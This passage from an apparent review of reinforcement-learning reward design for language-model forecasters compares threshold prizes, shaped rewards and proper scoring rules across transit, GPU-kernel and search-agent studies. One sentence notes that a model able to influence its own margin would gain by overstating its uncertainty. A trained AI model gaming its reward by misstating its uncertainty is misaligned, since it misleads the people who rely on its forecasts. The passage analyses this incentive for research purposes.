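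The best model, trained on the shaped reward with δ = 10 and α = 2, came within five minutes of the true duration for 47.1% of incidents. The strongest conventional method, a regression on the word fragments in each alert, did so for 34.9%, so the language model's rate was 35% higher. But the regression had a smaller average error, at 30.9 minutes against 39.9. By this measure, the language model was only slightly better than answering zero minutes to every alert, which would give an average error equal to the mean duration, or about 42.6 minutes. The reward probably explains part of the language model's high average error. Most incidents are short, and once a forecast is outside the tolerance, the reward is the same whether the incident lasted one hour or ten.

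The next table compares the three rewards for one 7-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. The prize and the shaped reward both had a tolerance of 30 minutes, and the shaped reward had α = 1.

| Reward | Within 5 minutes | Within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes | Average error, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 43.1% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 38.5 |
| Negative absolute error | 41.9% | 61.1% | 79.9% | 39.4 |
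| Threshold prize | 38.5% | 54.8% | 77.2% | 40.6 |

Fang, Zha and Di conclude that the binary prize is unstable. Several runs that used it lost five-minute accuracy near the end of training, and some never overtook the conventional methods. Fang, Zha and Di also call the switch from the shaped reward to the prize catastrophic. That seems too strong, because the model in the table still beat the best regression at five minutes, and models with the same prompt had started training at only 6–9%.

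The five-minute column is also a poor test of a 30-minute prize, because a forecast that misses by 25 minutes earns the same prize as a perfect one. The 30-minute column is fairer because it measures what the prize rewards, and the prize did worse there too. Likewise, training on negative absolute error produced a larger average error than training on the shaped reward, even though average error is what the first reward targets. Neither result would be likely if training had found the best behaviour under each reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how easily training can follow a reward than about which reward sets the best incentive.

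Some of the differences may be noise. Pairs of results that appear to come from the same configuration differ by up to 4% in five-minute accuracy. The 2.9% loss from negative absolute error is within that range, but the prize's 10.6% loss is well outside it.

### Tolerance and steepness

For a second model, with 8 billion parameters, the study varied the shaped reward.

| Tolerance δ, in minutes | Steepness α | Within 5 minutes | Average error, in minutes |
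|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 43.6% | 36.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 45.4% | 38.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 47.1% | 39.9 |
| 30 | 1 | 41.6% | 38.2 |
| 30 | 2 | 41.8% | 38.7 |

At a tolerance of 10 minutes, each increase in α, which brings the shaped reward closer to a threshold prize, improved five-minute accuracy but raised average error. This trend makes it hard to draw conclusions about prizes in general from the earlier comparison, which tried the prize only at 30 minutes. As the worked example on margins showed, either reward can do better when both use the same width, so each needs its own width.

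A 30-minute margin was probably too wide for these data. The published figures imply that roughly 85% of incidents lasted less than 73 minutes. A model that answered "30 minutes" to every alert, without reading it, would therefore have won a prize for forecasts within 30 minutes about four times in five, which is close to the best systems' success rate.

The study cannot show whether a prize leads a model to investigate, because the alerts averaged about 28 tokens and the models had no search tools. They could think longer about a signal problem at Brooklyn Bridge, but they could not find out whether a repair crew had arrived. The durations were also noisy, because another language model had inferred from later alerts when each incident ended.

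### Groups with nothing to compare

Under GRPO, a group in which every forecast wins the prize, or every forecast misses it, teaches the model nothing. With eight independent rollouts and a hit probability of p, the chance of this is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

| Hit probability | Groups of eight without a signal |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 68% | 5% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99.7% | 98% |

The 68% hit rate from the theoretically best margin therefore works well for training too. A margin far too narrow or far too wide wastes most of the computation. Increasing the group size helps only slowly. At a hit rate of 1%, even a group of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no hit.

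Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this problem advantage collapse. When the reward stays at zero, Verma recommends first checking whether rewards vary within groups and inspecting the code that extracts and verifies answers.

The signal also weakens as the hit rate approaches 0% or 100%. In a large group, the average size of a rollout's advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the hit rate. This is 1 at a hit rate of 50%, 0.93 at 68% and 0.20 at 1%. *Learning on the Job* targets a 50% hit rate because that maximises this average.

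Even a mixed group gives less information under a prize than under a shaped reward. Suppose an incident lasts 14 minutes and four of the forecasts are 12, 20, 30 and 45 minutes. A prize for forecasts within 30 minutes of the actual duration gives the first three the same reward and the last one nothing. The straight-line shaped reward gives them about 0.93, 0.80, 0.47 and 0, so training can reinforce the good forecast more than the two mediocre ones.

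Missing signals don't fully explain the prize's poor result in the transit study. DAPO removes the groups without a signal, yet the prize did only slightly better with it: accuracy within five minutes was 38.5% with DAPO and 37.4% with GRPO. The loss of information inside mixed groups may explain part of the remaining shortfall.

### Eight forecasts of one event

The calculation above assumes that hits are independent, but all eight rollouts start from the same alert and are scored against the same outcome. If the incident unexpectedly lasts three hours, they will probably all miss.

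Suppose forecast errors are normal and the margin is one standard deviation, so that 68% of forecasts hit. If the errors are independent, 5% of groups have no signal. The figure rises to about 13% if half of the variance in the errors is common to the whole group, and to about 57% if 90% is common. A high common share seems likely for real forecasts, since most of the uncertainty comes from the event itself and not from how one rollout reasons about it.

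The shared outcome also adds luck to the groups that remain. Suppose seven rollouts predict between 10 and 20 minutes, one predicts 85, and the incident lasts 90. The outlier gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4, even if the alert gave no reason to expect a long delay. Over thousands of incidents, short forecasts will win more often and training will favour them, but each group is weak evidence of which forecast was reasonable.

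Negative absolute error avoids the missing signal because two different forecasts almost always have different errors. But if the forecasts for the 90-minute incident all lie between 12 and 13 minutes, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these trivial differences into full-sized advantages. Training then pushes the model towards 13 minutes as strongly as it would push it from 12 to 60. This may be one reason why the reward did not minimise the error it measured.

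### A smooth reward as a prize with a random margin

One can build a smooth reward out of threshold prizes. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, did so while training language models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow and the movement of fluids. They start from a test that a program passes if its error L is no larger than a tolerance. Since a reasonable tolerance differs from one equation to another, they treat it as random. If the tolerance has an exponential distribution with mean T, a program passes with probability

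exp(−L/T)

and this probability is the reward for accuracy. In the same way, the straight-line reward in the transit study equals the average payout of a prize whose margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to δ.

This explains why partial credit weakens the incentive in Wu's model. At any level of precision, the marginal incentive under a random margin is an average over all possible margins. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best single margin gives at least as strong an incentive. Training still benefits from the average because it ranks any two forecasts inside the tolerance, while a single margin separates only those on opposite sides of its edge.

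Cai and colleagues found that their full reward beat a binary one by 8 to 13 percentage points and reduced the solutions' error by 38%. However, the binary reward checked only that a program ran and returned finite numbers in the right format. The comparison therefore shows that measuring accuracy helps, but not whether a graded measure is better than a well-chosen margin.

### Training on one threshold and testing at another

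A cleaner comparison comes from image recognition. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. The usual score is the area the drawn box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not overlap.

One version of the network was trained with a prize for a score above 0.5, another with a prize for a score above 0.75, and a third with the score itself as the reward. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which each version exceeded three different scores.

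| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Prize above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Full score | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Training on each prize worked as well as training on the full score when boxes were judged at that prize's threshold, but worse at stricter thresholds. A barely acceptable box earned the whole prize, so the reward did not encourage the network to draw a better one. Sampling more rollouts for each image did not fix this, because every box that met the threshold still received the same reward.

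For a principal who knows how much accuracy it needs, this result is more encouraging for prizes than the transit result, where the prize did worse even when judged at its own tolerance. Conditions were easier for the prize in the image experiment, because each image had between 16 and 1,024 rollouts instead of eight, and the true box was not a matter of chance. The training method also helped. It maximises the logarithm of the probability of success, rather than the probability itself as ordinary training does, and so gives more weight to images on which success is rare. For the full score, the method uses this logarithm at every possible threshold and averages the results.

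A graded reward was not enough by itself. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues used GRPO to train the network on the full score, it scored above 0.5 less often than it did with their own method, regardless of the number of rollouts.

Using the logarithm in forecasting would also change which reports are best. In the earlier subsidy example, extra sales had a 60% chance of being near zero and a 40% chance of being near 10,000. Under an ordinary threshold prize, the best policy is to report near zero every time, which wins in about 60% of cases if the margin covers each cluster. Over many such questions, the logarithm is highest when 60% of rollouts report near zero and 40% report near 10,000. The spread of the rollouts would show the principal how likely each outcome is, but a single rollout would win only 52% of the time rather than about 60%.

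### Predicting the right speed range

Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a hit-or-miss reward on a forecasting task with reliable outcomes in *GPU Forecasters*. Their model reads two versions of a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. It predicts how fast the second version is relative to the first by assigning probabilities to eight speed ranges and naming one of them. The basic reward is 1 if the named range is correct and 0 otherwise. A threshold prize centres the winning interval on the forecast, but these ranges have fixed edges, so a forecast can narrowly miss if the true speed lies near an edge.

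Two other versions added a score for the probabilities. One used the Brier score, extended to eight ranges, and the other used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which penalises probability more the further it is from the correct range. In the next table, average error is in multiples of the first kernel's speed, and calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

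| Training reward | Average error | Calibration error | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.643 | 0.441 | – |
| Correct range only | 0.761 | 0.410 | −812 tokens |
| Correct range plus CRPS | 0.743 | 0.416 | +184 tokens |
| Correct range plus Brier score | 0.773 | 0.335 | −982 tokens |

The hit-or-miss reward raised the average error by 18%, as one might expect when a distant miss gets the same reward as a near one. But the error also rose by 16% with CRPS, which does take distance into account. All three versions kept the reward for naming the exact range, and that shared reward may have mattered more than what the scores added.

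The effect on confidence is easier to attribute to the reward. In the original model, forecasts with higher confidence generally had smaller errors. Khan and colleagues measure departures from this pattern on a scale from 0, where error always falls as confidence rises, to 1, where it always rises. The original model scored 0.22. Training on the correct range alone raised this to 0.52, and adding the Brier score lowered it to 0.05. The basic reward does not depend on the probabilities the model states, so it does not discourage high confidence in a forecast that is far off.

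An engineer can use the model's confidence to decide when to check a forecast by running the kernel on a real processor, and can use its probabilities to choose which kernels to test first. When the model ranked the candidates this way, the speed of the best one tested, as a percentage of the fastest available candidate's speed, fell by 1.3 percentage points after training that rewarded only the correct range and rose by 2.1 points after training with the Brier score. Both changes are smaller than the original model's standard deviation of about 3.9 points between repeated runs, so they are weaker evidence than the change in confidence.

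With the hit-or-miss reward, the model's reasoning became 812 tokens shorter. The version with the Brier score shortened it even more, so the hit-or-miss form probably did not cause the drop. As in the transit study, the model could reason about the material it was given but could not gather more.

### Narrowing the margin during training

In theory, the margin should shrink as the forecaster improves, staying close to one standard deviation of its current error. The same idea has been used in robotics. *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) varied how close a learning agent had to come to a target to succeed. When the required accuracy was chosen according to where the agent was making progress, the tasks became progressively harder, and the agent learned more efficiently than with accuracies chosen at random. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching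 using Continuous Curriculum Learning* (2020) started a robot arm with a loose accuracy requirement and tightened it continuously, so that the arm could earn rewards while it learned basic skills.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *One RL to See Them All*, tested the idea on a model that handles both images and text. The task was again to draw boxes around objects. The reward was zero below a threshold and equal to the overlap score above it, so it combined a cut-off with partial credit. They compared three policies:

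- With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the model learned quickly, but its performance later declined.
- With a fixed threshold of 0.99, progress was steadier but much slower, because early attempts almost never earned anything.
- With a threshold of 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 for the next 15% and 0.99 after that, the model did best.

The late decline under the loose threshold resembles the one in the transit study. Ma and colleagues found that in individual images, the boxes became more accurate at first and then drifted among several rough positions around the object. They attribute the drift to how little the reward differed between those positions. A pure prize would remove even these small differences, so a similar drift could explain why transit models that had learned to come within five minutes later lost some of that accuracy.

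The choice of threshold steps also mattered. With a looser schedule that ended at 0.85, the model stopped improving early, while starting at 0.9 slowed the first stage of learning. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* found a similar limit when it varied the difficulty of the questions instead of the threshold. Across three repeated runs with GRPO, moving from medium to moderately harder questions improved the final model, but even harder questions made it worse.

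Adjusting the threshold according to the hit rate would seem to follow the theory more closely than a fixed schedule. Ma and colleagues tried a rule that raised the threshold one notch whenever the hit rate in a batch exceeded a target and lowered it one notch when the rate fell short. With a target of 90%, the threshold stalled at about 0.85. With targets of 70% or less, it reached 0.99 too early and training became unstable. The rule had no clear advantage over the fixed schedule. However, they judged these runs by how often the overlap exceeded 0.5, which would miss most of the gain in fine accuracy that a stricter threshold is meant to produce. The rule also reacted to every batch, and a slower one might have been more stable.

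Forecasting differs from drawing boxes because some forecast error is unavoidable. Suppose even the best forecast of heat pump sales has a standard deviation of 2,000 units. A schedule that narrows the margin to 200 units, whatever the model's progress, would reduce the hit rate to 8%. About half of all groups of eight would then contain no hit, even if hits were independent, and further training could not improve this. A rule that holds the hit rate near 68% would stop narrowing the margin at about 2,000 units. It therefore seems safer to tie the margin for forecasts to the measured hit rate, averaged over many questions, than to the number of training steps.

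A single margin also fits some questions better than others. In the transit data, durations have a standard deviation of about 9 minutes for station problems and 67 minutes for signal problems, so a 10-minute margin is generous for station problems and very strict for signal problems. A developer could set a separate margin for each category, based on past incidents. The category would have to come from the alert, because a model that influenced its own margin would gain by overstating its uncertainty.

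Narrowing the margin can also change the best report. If the model's belief about a duration is exponential, the best report equals the margin, as in the compressor example. Reducing the margin from 30 minutes to 5 would then change the best report from 30 minutes to 5, even though the model had learned nothing new about the incident. The model would have to spend part of its later training unlearning the earlier answer. Defining the margin as a ratio would reduce this problem, because the best report would change much less as the margin narrowed.

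## Experiments that train forecasters on proper scoring rules

The transit and graphics-processor models could not look for more evidence, and neither could the models in most experiments with proper scoring rules, the main alternative to a threshold prize. An exception is AlphaBet, a forecasting agent that Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained with search tools (*ALPHABET*, 2026). They measured improvements in the evidence it found separately from improvements in how it used that evidence.

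### Two reasons for a poor forecast

An agent can give a poor probability forecast because it found too little evidence, or because it drew the wrong probability from the evidence it found. To separate these causes, Ye and colleagues compare the agent's report with two ideal forecasts. One uses everything published by the forecast date, and the other uses only what the agent found. They prove that, for any strictly proper rule, the expected loss relative to the fully informed forecast is the sum of two parts:

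- the information gap, between the fully informed forecast and the best forecast from the agent's own evidence
- the reporting gap, between that best forecast and the agent's actual report

Under the Brier score, each gap is an average squared distance. Suppose the heat pump manufacturer asks an agent whether parliament will pass a subsidy. The articles the agent has read support a probability of 60%, but it reports 80%. One more article in the archive would move the justified probability to either 90% or 30%, with equal chance. The information gap is 0.3², or 0.09, and the reporting gap is 0.2², or 0.04. The average squared distance from the reported 80% to 90% and 30% is 0.13, the sum of the two gaps.

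The proof assumes that no later information leaks into the evidence. It also covers only the total, so training on the score could close one gap and leave the other unchanged.

The information gap roughly corresponds to a lack of precision in Wu's model, but the reporting gap covers more than dishonesty. If a language model opens the right article but misses the crucial paragraph, the error counts towards the reporting gap, even though the same mistake by a consultant would be poor research rather than dishonesty.

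### Training with search tools

AlphaBet started as GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues trained it on 1,028 resolved events from Forecast-Dojo, the replayable archive of prediction-market questions described earlier. The model had to forecast each event as of three to ten past dates, which gave 3,965 tasks. On each task, it could search the news, open articles and run calculations before assigning a probability to every option.

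The reward was the negative Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers and for calls to nonexistent tools. It did not penalize searching, but a rollout could make at most 200 tool calls.

The test used 230 later events, at 797 event dates in total. The Brier score in this study is the sum of the squared errors for all options, so it runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Favoured option correct |
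|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.771 | 22.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air with a written belief record, no training | 0.671 | 45.8% |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% |
| AlphaBet, trained on all dates | 0.626 | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% |

Training improved AlphaBet's Brier score from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions. On Forecast-Dojo, AlphaBet still trailed the crowd forecasts for the same dates, but training narrowed the gap in average logarithmic score from 0.73 to 0.40.

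The untrained model picked the right option almost twice as often as chance, but its Brier score was only slightly better than if it had given every option equal probability. Its probabilities must have been poor even when the option it rated most likely was right, so it could have improved a lot without finding any new evidence. The belief record, which made the untrained model write down and revise its probabilities as it researched, achieved more than half of AlphaBet's gain. That comparison somewhat overstates the belief record's benefit, because its score comes from an average of four forecasts, and averaging usually improves the score.

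Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date per event, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed, but by only 0.017 in the last three days. A version of AlphaBet that kept a notebook from one date to the next scored 0.630, no better than the version without one. Ye and colleagues suggest this happened because they rewarded each date separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that helped a later forecast.

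### Swapping readers and evidence

To find out where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues saved the search results and articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each collected. They then gave both collections to four models that could read but not search. This let them separate the effect of the evidence on the score from the effect of the model reading it, by changing one while keeping the other the same. Each of the four models also forecast from the question alone.

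| Reader | Question only | Untrained model's evidence | AlphaBet's evidence | Gain from better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.012 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.016 |
| AlphaBet | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.014 |

(The gains use unrounded scores.)

All four readers did better with AlphaBet's evidence, including two that had no part in its training, so AlphaBet had learned to find articles that are useful in general, not just ones that suit its own way of forecasting. The untrained model's evidence improved each reader's score by 0.10 to 0.12 compared with having no evidence, and AlphaBet's evidence increased that improvement by 10–16%.

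Replacing the untrained reader with AlphaBet produced a much larger improvement, 0.060 with evidence gathered by the untrained model and 0.058 with evidence gathered by AlphaBet. The total improvement, from the untrained model reading its own evidence to AlphaBet reading its own, was 0.074. Better reading and reporting therefore account for about four fifths of the total, and better searching for about one fifth.

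Some of that four fifths of the gain may have come from better reading rather than from stating probabilities better. AlphaBet beat the untrained model by 0.035 even with no evidence, presumably because its default probabilities were better. If that advantage carried over unchanged, the remaining 0.023 to 0.025 came from getting more out of the same articles. If careful reading counts as investigation, as it would for a principal who hired a consultant, then investigation accounts for about half of the 0.074.

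The swap test also explains only part of the headline improvement of 0.105. The untrained model scored 0.731 when it did its own research but 0.702 when it read the saved results of that research. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because an unusable answer received the worst possible score in the main test but counted as equal probabilities in the swap test. Some of AlphaBet's gain may therefore come from finishing its forecasts properly.

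### Training on evidence already supplied

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave their model the evidence, which is the more common approach. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Their model, OpenForecaster, received up to five passages from older articles with each question, and replied with one answer and its confidence. Training evidently made it a much better forecaster without teaching it to search, and with 8 billion parameters it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model about fifteen times its size.

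Ye and colleagues used this method to retrain GLM-4.5-Air on newly generated questions so they could compare the method with their own. They gave the retrained model the same search tools as AlphaBet. It made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 before retraining. Its Brier score on Forecast-Dojo was 0.765, slightly worse than before retraining, but its score on FutureX improved from 0.612 to 0.583.

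The Forecast-Dojo score probably understates this model's skill, because the model named only one answer and the researchers divided the remaining probability equally among the other options, about seven on average. Dividing the probability this way does not affect the drop in tool calls. The model had nothing to search during training, so searching could not earn any reward, and a weaker habit of searching would not be surprising.

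However, tool calls measure visible effort, and making four fewer calls does not necessarily make a forecast less precise. Published results rarely allow a full comparison of effort with accuracy. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot audit of eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents, none of which reported the cost of running the models.

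A model given a research tool during training may not learn to use it. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters that could read old versions of Wikipedia articles up to five times per question. When rewarded according to the eventual outcomes, the models consistently ended up answering 50% to every question.

Levy blames the randomness of single outcomes, and a simulation using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 supports this explanation. When Levy rewarded a small model more for answers closer to the true one, it got about 75% of the problems right. Levy then treated each true answer as the percentage chance of a yes, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and scored the model against the draw. The model got about 65% right, no better than the 67.5% it got when Levy rewarded only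 the format of its replies. AlphaBet also learned from single outcomes, but it started from a much larger model.

### Five rules with the same honest answer

Strictly proper rules differ in how heavily they penalise a given error. To test whether this matters in training, Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B five times on 7,076 of their resolved yes-or-no questions, changing only the rule. They tested each version on 965 others. The prompts included summaries of relevant news, and the model could not search.

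Three of the rules were the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores. The other two came from a family in which the developer chooses the range of probabilities that matters most. Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%. If the true probability is p, a small reporting error of m lowers the expected reward by about

½w(p)m²

where w(p) is the rule's weight at p. Under Beta(8,8), the weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of the weight at 50%. That is an odd fit for these questions, because fewer than three in ten resolved as yes.

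In the next table, the Brier score is the single squared error used in earlier sections. The last three columns give a statistical model's estimates of how much of the improvement came from changes in bias, noise and information, as percentages of the untrained model's Brier score. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, and information is variation that tracks the outcome.

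| Training reward | Brier score | Average tokens | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 663 | – | – | – |
| Brier | 0.165 | 1,089 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 454 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 790 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 363 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 2,692 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

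The version trained on Beta(8,8) wrote more than seven times as much as the one trained on the spherical score, and had the worst Brier score of the five. A principal who took long reasoning for careful work would have chosen the wrong forecaster. The long reasoning may still have had some use, because by these estimates this version gained as much information as the one trained on the Brier score, though it was noisier and corrected less of its bias. Nohara and colleagues saw a similar pattern in mathematics, where longer reasoning made individual answers vary more.

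Reduced bias contributed more than increased information under every scoring rule, although the two contributions were almost equal under Beta(8,8). This is consistent with the swap test, in which most of the gain came from better use of evidence. Every version here had the same evidence, so any extra information had to come from reading it better.

The main comparison used one training run per rule, so chance could explain some of the differences. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the Brier and logarithmic rewards, the Brier-trained models scored between 0.1635 and 0.1682, a range wider than the gap between the best and fourth-best rules in the table. The logarithmic reward averaged slightly better than the Brier reward, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. The difference in error profile replicated better, with the Brier-trained models again having more information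 and the logarithmic-trained models less noise. They did not repeat the Beta(8,8) run, so its length and poor score come from a single run.

### Rewarding both the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues compared their reward, h − (q − h)², which encourages both correct answers and honestly stated confidence, with a reward for correctness alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

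| Training and prompt | Correct | Calibration error | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Correctness only, asked to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| Correctness plus Brier term, told not to analyse its uncertainty | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

The Brier term made the stated confidence far more reliable and left accuracy almost unchanged. In mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy at 72.7% instead of 72.9%. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since asking the other model to analyse its uncertainty barely helped. The extra tokens went into judging the answer and did not make it more accurate.

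The difference persisted on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where training on correctness alone raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46 and the combined reward lowered it to 0.21. A developer could also keep the correctness reward and train a separate model to judge the answers. On the original questions, this gave a calibration error of 0.07 and kept the full 63.0% accuracy, but it required running two models.

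Chandak and colleagues found a weakness in the combined reward, which they call a Brier score, on difficult forecasts. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.01 on average, the square of that chance. This is hardly more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence, and their model gave that answer about 40% of the time.

They added a second reward of 1 for a correct answer, which raised the expected value of the same guess to 0.11. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers. Accuracy improved, and the stated confidence remained as good. When rewarded only for correctness, the model was so overconfident that its average score under the original formula was below zero, worse than if it had always claimed no confidence. These results fit the earlier worked example, in which a smaller weight on confidence led to more precision. A reward for being right gives the forecaster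 a reason to attempt a hard question, and the Brier term mainly improves the confidence it states.

### When GRPO rewards overconfidence

A training method can remove a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO trains models to be overconfident because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

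Suppose a subsidy has a 70% chance of passing, and the forecasts in a group lie between 68% and 72%. If it passes, the highest forecast beats the lowest by 0.024 on the Brier score. If it fails, the lowest beats the highest by 0.056. Weighted by probability, both differences equal 0.0168 (0.7 × 0.024 and 0.3 × 0.056), so they cancel and training leaves the forecasts near 70%. Dividing the scores by the group's standard deviation makes the two differences the same size. The higher forecasts then gain as much when the subsidy passes as they lose when it fails, and because it passes 70% of the time, training pushes the forecasts up.

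Ye and colleagues extend this analysis to any number of options. In a large group that shares the same evidence, the division makes training aim at probabilities proportional to

q(k)/σ(k)

where q(k) is the justified probability of option k, and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards if k turns out to be correct. For a yes-or-no question with forecasts close together, this reduces to a simple rule: the odds that training aims at are the true odds multiplied by the odds in the current forecasts. With a true probability of 70% and forecasts near 70%, the target is about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is about 93%. They keep moving towards certainty unless the true probability is exactly 50%. The same rule follows for every smooth proper score, so changing from the Brier score to the logarithmic one doesn't help.

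Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a simulation with 20 kinds of event. Their model could output probabilities from 1% to 99%. With the division, it learned to output 1% for every event with a probability below 50% and 99% for every other event. They then trained a language model to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

| Task | Calibration error with division | Without | Accuracy with division | Without |
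|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated events | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

A developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. Two other common training methods, which do not divide by the group's standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

AlphaBet's developers repeated the comparison with search tools. Their model reached a Brier score of 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it when trained on the logarithmic score, and 0.763 and 0.673 when trained on the Brier score. Both versions with the division scored worse than the untrained model, which reached 0.731. Unusable answers account for about half of the gap in the Brier-trained pair, with 121 under the division and 3 without it. The logarithmic pair had almost equal numbers of unusable answers, so it gives clearer evidence of the division's effect.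 Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair.

The formula does not fully describe this training, because rollouts in the same group may search differently and find different evidence. With more than two options, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between options, although in these runs it made forecasts too extreme.

Levy added a note to the thesis in October 2026 regretting the use of the division, which probably weakened the results from training on outcomes. The division doesn't obviously explain why those models answered 50% to everything, since it usually pushes forecasts away from 50%.

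A threshold prize can be less vulnerable to distortion from dividing rewards by their standard deviation. In the earlier example with extra sales near either zero or 10,000, suppose some rollouts report one number, the rest report the other, and the margin covers each cluster. Whichever cluster is right, one set of rollouts wins and the other loses, so the standard deviation of the rewards is the same. Dividing by it changes the size of the training step but still favours the more likely answer. With three or more competing answers, the standard deviation can depend on which one is right, so the division can distort the prize too.
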